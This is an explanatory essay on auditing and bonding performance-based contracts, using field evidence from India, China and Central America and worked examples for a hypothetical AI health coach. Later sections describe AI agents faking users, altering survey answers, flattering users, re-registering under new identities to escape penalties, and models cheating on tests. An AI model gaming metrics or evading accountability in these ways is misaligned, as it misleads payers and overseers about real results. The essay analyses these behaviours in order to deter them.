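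If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, objects that this makes the auditor's work merely advisory and that nobody has to publish the audit reports. Overruling an auditor can correct a dishonest report or protect a factory from an honest one, and outsiders who hadn't seen the report could not tell which had happened.

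The national scheme was still being set up at the end of 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change published a list of eligible bidders to run it. The rules firmly commit to only one of the four parts tested in Gujarat, random assignment. The experiment can't show how well random assignment works without the other three.

### Instruments that report for themselves

Automatic instruments can remove the need for a person to record readings. China automated its air monitors on different days in different places. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used these switches to make 654 comparisons between reports from just before and just after automation. Real pollution changes with the weather and the season, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a new monitor comes into use.

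Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings were right and the air had not changed, the earlier reports had shown about 74 per cent (1/1.35) of the true level. A working-paper version by Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, where residents most needed a warning.

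People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after automation. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the earlier figures had led people to take too few precautions. The false readings therefore harmed residents as well as misleading the government.

Automating a measurement does not stop people from tampering with what enters the instrument. Officials in Xi'an, for example, blocked the intake of an air-quality monitor. A wristwatch that sent sleep data straight to the payer would have the same weakness, since the operator could ask somebody else to wear it.

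J-PAL also describes a pollution market in Surat, Gujarat, that relies on devices sending continuous readings from factory chimneys. Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than factories under the ordinary rules. Because both groups had the devices, the experiment shows the effect of the market rather than of automatic measurement. It does show that a regulator can run a market on such readings.

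### Why cameras worked for teachers and time clocks failed for nurses

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, used tamper-resistant devices to check the attendance of both teachers and nurses. The two programmes ran in the same district within a few years of each other.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, studied 57 small village schools with cameras and 56 without. Each school had one teacher and closed whenever that teacher stayed away. In the schools with cameras, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and tape and seals protected the camera's date and time settings. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work, and 50 more for each further day. Teachers without cameras earned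 a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

A separate team visited every school unannounced once a month and did not share its findings with Seva Mandir. Over 30 months, it found teachers absent on 21 per cent of visits to the camera schools and 42 per cent of visits to the others. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary from a research organisation, reports that pupils in the camera schools received about 30 per cent more days of teaching. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. The payment depended only on attendance, so teachers could have turned up and sat idle, but the team found those who turned up teaching as often as their colleagues in the other schools.

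The visits also showed how often teachers fooled the cameras. The visits and the camera data agreed on 80 per cent of the 1,337 days that had both. On 13 per cent of the days, the school was open but the photographs didn't qualify, so most of the errors cost teachers money. The teacher had left in the middle of the day and come back for the closing photograph on only 4 per cent.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how Seva Mandir monitored nurses' attendance at government health centres in 2006 and 2007. Nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day, using a time and date stamping machine that was locked in place and protected by a password. If a nurse missed more than half of those days in a month, the health administration was supposed to dock their pay for each absence, and to suspend them after a second such month.

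| | Teachers | Nurses at centres with one nurse, on monitored days |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the device | Seva Mandir | Seva Mandir |
| Who ruled on excuses and paid the wages | Seva Mandir | Government health officials |
| Early attendance, monitored and unmonitored staff | 79% and 58%, over 30 months | 59% and 30%, over six months |
| Later attendance, monitored and unmonitored staff | 72% and 61%, after four years | 43% and 43%, over the next eight months |

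As nurses stopped coming to work, the absences in their official records did not rise. Instead, the registers filled with "exempt days", when a nurse claimed to be away on other duties, and with days when the machine was out of order. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine went unmonitored until Seva Mandir could meet her to replace it, so nurses gained by avoiding that meeting.

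Only the health officials could confirm whether an exempt day was real. Banerjee and colleagues asked them for a list and did not get one. Official meetings had not become more frequent, but claims of survey and immunisation work in the villages had, and nobody could check those claims. The researchers conclude that the officials either gave nurses false excuses or let them invent their own. This spared the officials a confrontation with the nurses. Because everyone had followed the rules on paper, the district head had no grounds to punish anyone.

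The teachers' scheme had a similar loophole, because a teacher whose camera broke received credit for the missing day, but there is no sign that teachers abused it much. Seva Mandir wanted its schools open, and it controlled the cameras, the pay and which absences were excused. The health administration controlled the nurses' pay and which of their absences were excused, but it did not want the trouble of enforcing the rules.

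Other differences could have mattered. The teachers had short contracts and many people wanted their jobs, while some of the nurses had tenure. The teachers earned more with every extra day, while a nurse who came to work half the time lost no pay. Nobody assigned the two kinds of employer at random, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

A smart contract would have docked the nurses' pay automatically, but it would have depended on the same officials to say which absences were exempt. The health coach's contract might similarly leave out users who were in hospital or had moved away. If the operator decided which users to leave out, it could exclude the unhappiest ones and the contract would still pay in full.

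Strict enforcement can also make it harder to recruit staff. In *Deal with the Devil*, Dhaliwal and Hanna (2014) studied a reform that made truancy harder at Indian health centres. Staff became less satisfied, and the centres found it harder to hire nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists. Dhaliwal and Hanna describe tolerated truancy as part of an implicit deal that lets governments keep staff in remote places on a limited budget. An official who excuses a nurse's absence may be weak or corrupt, or may be trying to keep the post filled.

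Higher attendance by the nurses did not bring in more patients. Even while the scheme worked, an open centre had fewer than one patient on average at any time. The machines had measured attendance correctly, but villagers had largely stopped using the service.

### Paying on somebody else's survey

Attendance is a step towards health or learning. The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, which began in the early 2010s, paid governments for results closer to the final goal. It aimed to improve health care for the poorest people in Central America and the Mexican state of Chiapas. The Inter-American Development Bank ran it with money from private foundations, donor governments and each participating country. A country that met enough of its targets got back half of its own contribution to spend on health.

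The figures that decided payment came from household surveys and clinic inspections by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, not from governments. Staff at the institute, which is part of the University of Washington, had earlier exposed the inflated vaccination counts under GAVI. A health ministry could no longer earn the money by adding children to a list, though it could still neglect whatever the targets left out.

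In El Salvador, the economists Pedro Bernal, Pablo Celhay and Sebastian Martinez compared areas in this scheme with areas that received ordinary aid for the same health reform. They estimated that tying aid to results roughly doubled the increase in preventive care. The study is weaker evidence than the Rwandan experiment because the government had not assigned the areas at random and the data came from the health system's own records. It also can't separate the effect of the independent surveys from the effect of the payment.

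The Educate Girls bond in Rajasthan paid for the difference between pupils with and without the programme. Educate Girls, a charity, worked in 166 schools from 2015 to 2018 to enrol girls and improve children's reading and arithmetic. The UBS Optimus Foundation provided about $270,000, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to repay it according to results. Eighty per cent of the payment depended on learning and 20 per cent on enrolment.

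IDinsight, an independent evaluator, randomly divided villages between the programme and a comparison group and tested the children in both. The investor therefore earned nothing for gains that would have happened anyway, a protection that the Utah preschool bond lacked.

After two years, Educate Girls had reached only about half of its three-year learning target. It changed its teaching, and in the final year pupils in its schools gained 79 per cent more than those in the comparison schools. It finished at 160 per cent of the target, and the investor earned an annual return of 15 per cent. The low second-year figure is mild evidence that the tests were not manipulated, because people who could manipulate them would have had little reason to wait.

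The enrolment payment was less secure because it depended on how many of the eligible girls on a list had enrolled, with no comparison group. The charity could therefore be paid for girls who would have gone to school anyway. Enrolment carried only a fifth of the weight, which limited how much these girls could add to the total payment.

Testing thousands of children in hundreds of schools is a lot of measurement for a $270,000 investment, though the cost makes more sense if the results also help other payers decide what to fund. The health coach's payer could get a similar comparison more cheaply by inviting 2,000 people to apply and letting a random half start six months later. The operator must have no contact with the people waiting, so that it can't lower their scores.

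### Insurance that pays on the weather

Index insurance, such as the rainfall scheme for US ranchers, pays when an outside measurement crosses a set level. Farmers can't collect by neglecting a field or exaggerating losses, as they could with older crop insurance, because the payment doesn't depend on the condition of the field. Somebody can still tamper with a rain gauge, so some insurers use satellite readings of vegetation instead.

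The drawback of index insurance is basis risk, meaning that the index may not match the farmer's loss. Rain can fall on the gauge and miss a field ten kilometres away, or pests can destroy a crop in a year of perfect rain. *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Daniel Clarke, 2016) cites an analysis of 270 such products in one Indian state. In that analysis, a farmer who lost an entire crop had on average about a one in three chance of receiving nothing. Other farmers receive payouts without having lost anything.

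The problem remains when satellites are used to estimate outcomes. In northern Kenya, an insurance scheme for herders estimates livestock deaths from satellite images of how green the pasture is. Nathaniel Jensen, Christopher Barrett and Andrew Mude found in 2016 that insured households still faced, on average, 69 per cent of their original risk from large losses. One reason is that animals die of disease and accidents as well as drought.

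Insurance works best with a measurement that the insured person can't influence, but a contract that pays for performance needs one that the paid party can influence only by doing the work. The health coach's payer therefore can't simply switch to an index. If the payer paid according to average national life satisfaction, the operator could hardly falsify or improve the figure, so it would have no reason to do the work.

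An index could still help by removing changes in wellbeing that the coach did not cause. The contract might subtract the change in a national wellbeing survey from the change among the coach's users. The operator could manipulate a small comparison group but not the national figure. However, the coach's users might differ from the rest of the country, which is a form of basis risk.

### Using AI to audit

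Rechecks are expensive because people have to do them, and payers have begun to use AI to cut the cost. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all eligible Medicare Advantage contracts each year instead of about 60. It planned to use AI to flag diagnoses that medical records did not support, and to increase its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000 to review the flagged diagnoses and make the decisions.

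That could make it practical to check every payment instead of a sample. But software that reads a medical record can only check whether the record supports the claim. If a doctor wrote down a false diagnosis, the record will support a false claim. Reading records could not have replaced the new samples that the colleges in Gujarat took from the factory's chimneys and drains.

An AI interviewer might call randomly chosen users to collect new evidence for the health coach's payer. This would cost much less than $20 an interview, but fake users could answer an AI's calls as easily as they answer a survey. No published trial appears to have tested whether AI audits reduce falsification in contracts that pay for human outcomes.

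### Which features have researchers tested separately?

The checks that worked best have several features in common, but most of the experiments introduced them together.

| Feature | Where it helped | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| The paid party neither chooses nor pays the measurer | Gujarat | None from an experiment, since it came with rechecks and higher fees |
| Surprise visits | Gujarat; the researchers' visits to schools | In Gujarat, some signs that auditors became more accurate after a recheck |
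| Pay for accurate measurement | Gujarat | A jump in reported pollution when the bonus began |
| An automatic instrument | Chinese air monitors | Fairly strong, because reports changed abruptly on the day of the switch |
| Outside measurement of results | Salud Mesoamérica; Educate Girls | None comparing the same contract with and without it |
| Willingness to enforce | The teachers' cameras | None from an experiment, though the nurses' scheme failed without it |

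The teachers' scheme combined monitoring with pay, but a detail of its pay rule helps to separate their effects. A teacher who had worked only five days with five days left in the month would earn 500 rupees whether or not they turned up again. On the first day of the next month, work could count towards a bonus again. Attendance among such teachers jumped when the month changed, but it did not jump among teachers who were already earning the bonus. Both groups were monitored by camera throughout, so money must have mattered. In the researchers' model, pay accounts for the whole improvement, but the study had no group of teachers with cameras and a flat wage to confirm this.

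Duflo and colleagues cite other evidence that pay and checks depend on each other. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, tested audits on their own in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken told a random group of villages beforehand that their chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4 per cent to 100 per cent. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials had really cost. The certain audit cut missing spending from 28 per cent to around 20 per cent. A check can therefore work without surprise if it is certain and the evidence is hard to remove.

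Expecting an audit also led villages to give more of the project's jobs to relatives of the people in charge, which the auditors were less likely to penalise. If its survey records were strictly audited, the health coach's operator might similarly leave the records alone and put more effort into influencing what users say.

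## Can a contract be set so that corrupting the measurement does not pay?

When nobody audits the health coach, lowering its rate of pay reduces falsification and real help in the same proportion. A contract can avoid that trade-off by making the operator lose money when an audit finds falsification.

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person offends if they expect to gain more that way than by spending the same time and money on something else. To apply this to a wellbeing contract, let G be the payment gained by cheating, C the cost of cheating, p the chance that an audit detects it, and B the bond that the operator then loses. If detection also cancels the payment, a cheat expects to make

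(1 − p)G − C − pB,

so cheating does not pay when

B > ((1 − p)G − C)/p.

Suppose the coach has 5,000 users and its operator can fake the whole 0.4-point rise for $5,000. At $50 per user per point, the false rise brings in $100,000.

| Chance of detection | Bond needed if detection cancels the payment | Yearly cost of that bond at 5% interest | Bond needed if the payment is already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
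| 1% | $9.4 million | $470,000 | $9.5 million |
| 10% | $850,000 | $42,500 | $950,000 |
| 50% | $90,000 | $4,500 | $190,000 |
| 90% | about $5,600 | $280 | about $105,600 |

At 95 per cent the payer needs no bond, because the payment a cheat can expect only just covers the cost of cheating.

### Spending on audits or on bonds

If the audits are accurate, an honest operator never forfeits its bond, but it still loses the interest on the money. Suppose an audit of 400 users costs $8,000 and always detects cheating. If the payer audits one contract in ten, audits cost an average of $800 per contract and a year's interest on the bond costs $42,500. If it audits half of them, audits cost $4,000 and interest costs $4,500. The cheapest combination is to audit about 77 per cent of contracts and require a bond of about $23,400, for a total cost of roughly $7,300 per contract.

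Rare audits backed by a large bond are a false economy here, because a bond costs every honest operator money from the first day. The economics of law enforcement often favors rare checks with large fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain that a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If offenders don't mind risk, the state saves money by catching few of them and fining those few as much as they can pay. That works because a fine, unlike a bond, costs nothing until somebody breaks the law.

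*AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing an economy of AI agents, has this problem. The stakes in its prototype would deter misconduct only for gains of up to about ten cents, and it warns that anyone handling real money must raise them. Some of its examples use stakes large enough to deter misconduct for gains of $100,000 or more. At that level, only agents with cheap or idle capital could sensibly take on the riskiest work, so a small, honest coaching company might have to leave the market to a large one.

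Becker also noted a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In his model, this implies that offenders like taking risks, and early studies of seven serious crimes fitted that pattern. This is another reason to prefer audits, though a company or software may not share that liking for risk.

### When the audit is wrong

Audits deter cheating only to the extent that they detect it. If the payer audits half of all contracts but each audit has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating, p is 20 per cent and the bond rises from $90,000 to $375,000. Auditing every contract would raise p only to 40 per cent.

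Audits can also condemn honest operators. Polinsky and Shavell show that this weakens deterrence as well, because an operator that might lose its bond anyway has less reason to stay honest. Let a be the chance of an audit, d the chance that it catches a cheat, and m the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest operator, who then loses the bond. Cheating doesn't pay when

B > ((1 − ad)G − C)/(a(d − m)).

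If auditors check half the contracts, and catch nine in ten of the cheats they audit but wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest operators, the bond has to be $125,000. An honest operator then has a 5 per cent chance of losing the bond, which is an expected cost of $6,250.

### Other terms a contract can set

**Delayed payment.** Money that the payer still holds works as a bond, which is why the last column of the table is always $100,000 higher than the second. A delay also gives auditors more time. Waiting a year for $100,000 costs an honest operator $5,000 at 5 per cent interest. If the extra year raises the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent, the bond falls by $760,000, which saves $38,000 in interest. The wait would cost more for a small company that has to borrow to pay its staff. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests holding an agent's reward until somebody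 has verified the work. An agent that broke the rules would forfeit the reward and pay a penalty proportional to the violation.

**Recovery of past payments.** When p is 10 per cent, a payer that can reclaim $300,000 from earlier years needs a bond of $550,000 instead of $850,000. But recovery works only if the operator still has the money, and a new operator has no past payments to lose. An honest operator cannot safely spend its earnings until the recovery period ends, and a mistaken finding costs it far more.

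**A cap on the total.** Capping the payment at $50,000 lowers the required bond to $400,000 when the chance of detection is 10 per cent. To eliminate the bond, the payer would have to lower the cap to about $5,600. An honest coach that raised satisfaction by 0.4 points would then lose more than $94,000 in payment.

**Flatter payment.** Halving the rate to $25 per point also limits the false gain to $50,000, so it lowers the bond as much as the cap does. But it halves the reward for every real improvement, including the first 0.2 points, which the cap leaves fully rewarded. The payer can replace the operator's lost income with a fixed fee, but the operator receives that fee even if the coach helps nobody.

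**The payer can set a fixed fee and use the measurement only for learning.** Pay then doesn't depend on the score, so G is zero and the operator has no direct reason to falsify it. But a good coach earns no more than a poor one, so something else has to motivate good coaching. And if the payer renews contracts only for coaches with high scores, and a contract brings $20,000 of profit a year for five years, a false score is again worth $100,000. The payer can avoid this by using the scores to compare coaching methods, and not to decide which operators to keep.

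### What changes when the paid party is an AI agent

A penalty deters only those who have something to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. In a later example, someone with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. An AI agent may own nothing except the contents of a crypto wallet, which it may be able to empty before anyone detects the cheating.

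One answer is to require assets in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a rule keeps out some people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement is lower than the full harm the activity could cause. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a version for AI agents modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that limited its owner's liability. Each agent would have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

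The same paper points out that an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and return with new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes one company and opens another. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. In their simplest comparison, which ignores the future value of the reputation, cheating pays more than honest work when

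(θ − f − s(1 − a))v − k > 0.

Here v is the value that clients entrust to the agent, θ the share it could take, f its normal fee, s the share it must stake, a the cost of locking up each dollar of stake, and k the cost of starting again under a new name. Suppose θ is 80 per cent, f is 5 per cent, a is 4 per cent and k is $5,000. An agent entrusted with $10,000 needs a stake of about $2,600 to remove the temptation, while one entrusted with $100,000 needs about $73,000. The cost of a new name is fixed, so it matters less as the agent's business grows.

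Linking agents to their owner makes bonds much cheaper. Suppose the operator divides its 5,000 users among ten copies of the coach, each with its own name, a possible false gain of $10,000 and a cheating cost of $500. If the payer has a 10 per cent chance of catching each copy that cheats, each needs an $85,000 bond, for a total of $850,000. If the payer knows that all ten belong to one operator, it can cancel every payment and take a shared bond as soon as it catches any of them. One $85,000 bond is then enough, because the chance of detection rises with the number of copies that cheat, reaching 65 per cent if all ten do. However, an honest operator would lose all ten payments and the shared bond if the payer wrongly found that one copy had cheated.

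Tomašev and colleagues would make such a link a condition of entering their market for AI agents. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would have a cryptographic identity registered to a verified legal owner. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it for legal action. Chan, Wei and colleagues also note that, with existing tools, some online services can trace an agent only to a pseudonym, and people can strip identifying data from what an agent produces. A registered owner may also lack the money to pay damages.

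### Who should answer for the agent?

Current law mostly holds people and companies responsible for what AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that case and California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The alleged attacks behind the suit include the July break-in at Hugging Face.

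Blycha and colleagues argue that today's technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose an official registry. They also warn that if owners were liable for all harm regardless of fault, and could not practically insure against it, many would not use agents.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) compares three ways to cover harm caused by an agent: its creator or operator pays, an insurer pays, or the agent pays from its own stake. The paper objects to the first because operators would keep agents under tight control to limit their liability. For an AI coach that talks to depressed people, tight control is a reason to choose that arrangement. The paper recommends starting with the operator's liability and moving towards insurance and stakes later.

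Insurance can replace missing assets, but whether it deters cheating depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's example, the person with $100,000 buys $500,000 of cover for $5,000. Taking enough care to cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point now saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If the insurer cannot observe that care, the premium doesn't reward it, and the cover removes much of the reason to take it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) adds that the law has to make cover compulsory, because people with few assets have no reason to insure against claims they could never pay. An insurer for the health coach would face the same problem as the payer, since it would have to judge whether the coach's gains were real.

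*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes insurance in which the company that provides an agent registers specific promises about what the agent will not do. Because a log can show whether an agent edited a survey record, a promise never to do so is easier to insure than a promise never to flatter a user into a higher answer.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that making people liable will not be enough, because an owner may be bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful one cannot watch every decision an agent makes. They propose the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It could hold property and be sued. The AI systems would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep unreliable agents away from its assets.

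The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki disagrees, arguing that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime and that the law should ban them. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make wrongdoing easier to trace. Their argument also assumes an agent that weighs gains against losses, but many models cheat on tests where they have nothing to gain, probably out of habits learned in training. A fine would not change such a habit unless the people responsible retrained or replaced the model. This is a reason to take the bond from the operator, who can do both.

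### When nobody can establish the truth

As the chance of detection, p, approaches zero, the required bond grows without limit, and at zero no bond deters manipulation. At a 0.1 per cent chance of detection, the operator in the example would need to deposit about $95 million to protect a $100,000 payment.

One counterargument is that a payer needs to check only a few users, as long as it picks them at random. The chance of catching a cheat can be much higher than the chance of checking any particular user. Suppose the operator produces the whole 0.4-point rise by inventing 500 of its 5,000 users. At $20 a visit, an auditor could spend $1,000 trying to visit 50 randomly chosen users, 1 per cent of the total, and would have a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one who doesn't exist.

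Altered answers are also easy to catch if the lie is large. Suppose an auditor interviews 400 random users, individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the operator is condemned under the contract if the audited average is more than 0.2 points below the reported one. This rule catches a 0.4-point lie about 98 per cent of the time and wrongly condemns an honest operator about 2 per cent of the time. At that detection rate, the payer needs no bond to deter the lie.

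Small lies are harder to deter. The same audit catches a 0.1-point lie only 16 per cent of the time. If that lie costs $1,250 and brings in $25,000, deterring it takes a bond of about $146,000, and even smaller lies need larger bonds. The payer can avoid the problem by basing payment on the auditor's average instead of the operator's, so that altering the records earns nothing. An honest operator then bears the sampling error, which would typically raise or lower its payment by about $25,000.

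So small random samples can be enough when the operator has invented users or changed real users' answers. But if the coach has influenced what real users say, even interviewing all 5,000 would not raise p.

A payer could look for indirect evidence, such as whether the rise disappears after users stop talking to the coach. In Chicago, test gains that vanished the next year helped expose teachers who had altered answer sheets. But the benefits of honest coaching may fade too. If such a test caught 30 per cent of manipulative coaches and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of honest ones, the bond would have to be $1.3 million even with an audit of every contract. To earn $100,000, an honest operator would face a one in four chance of losing the bond.
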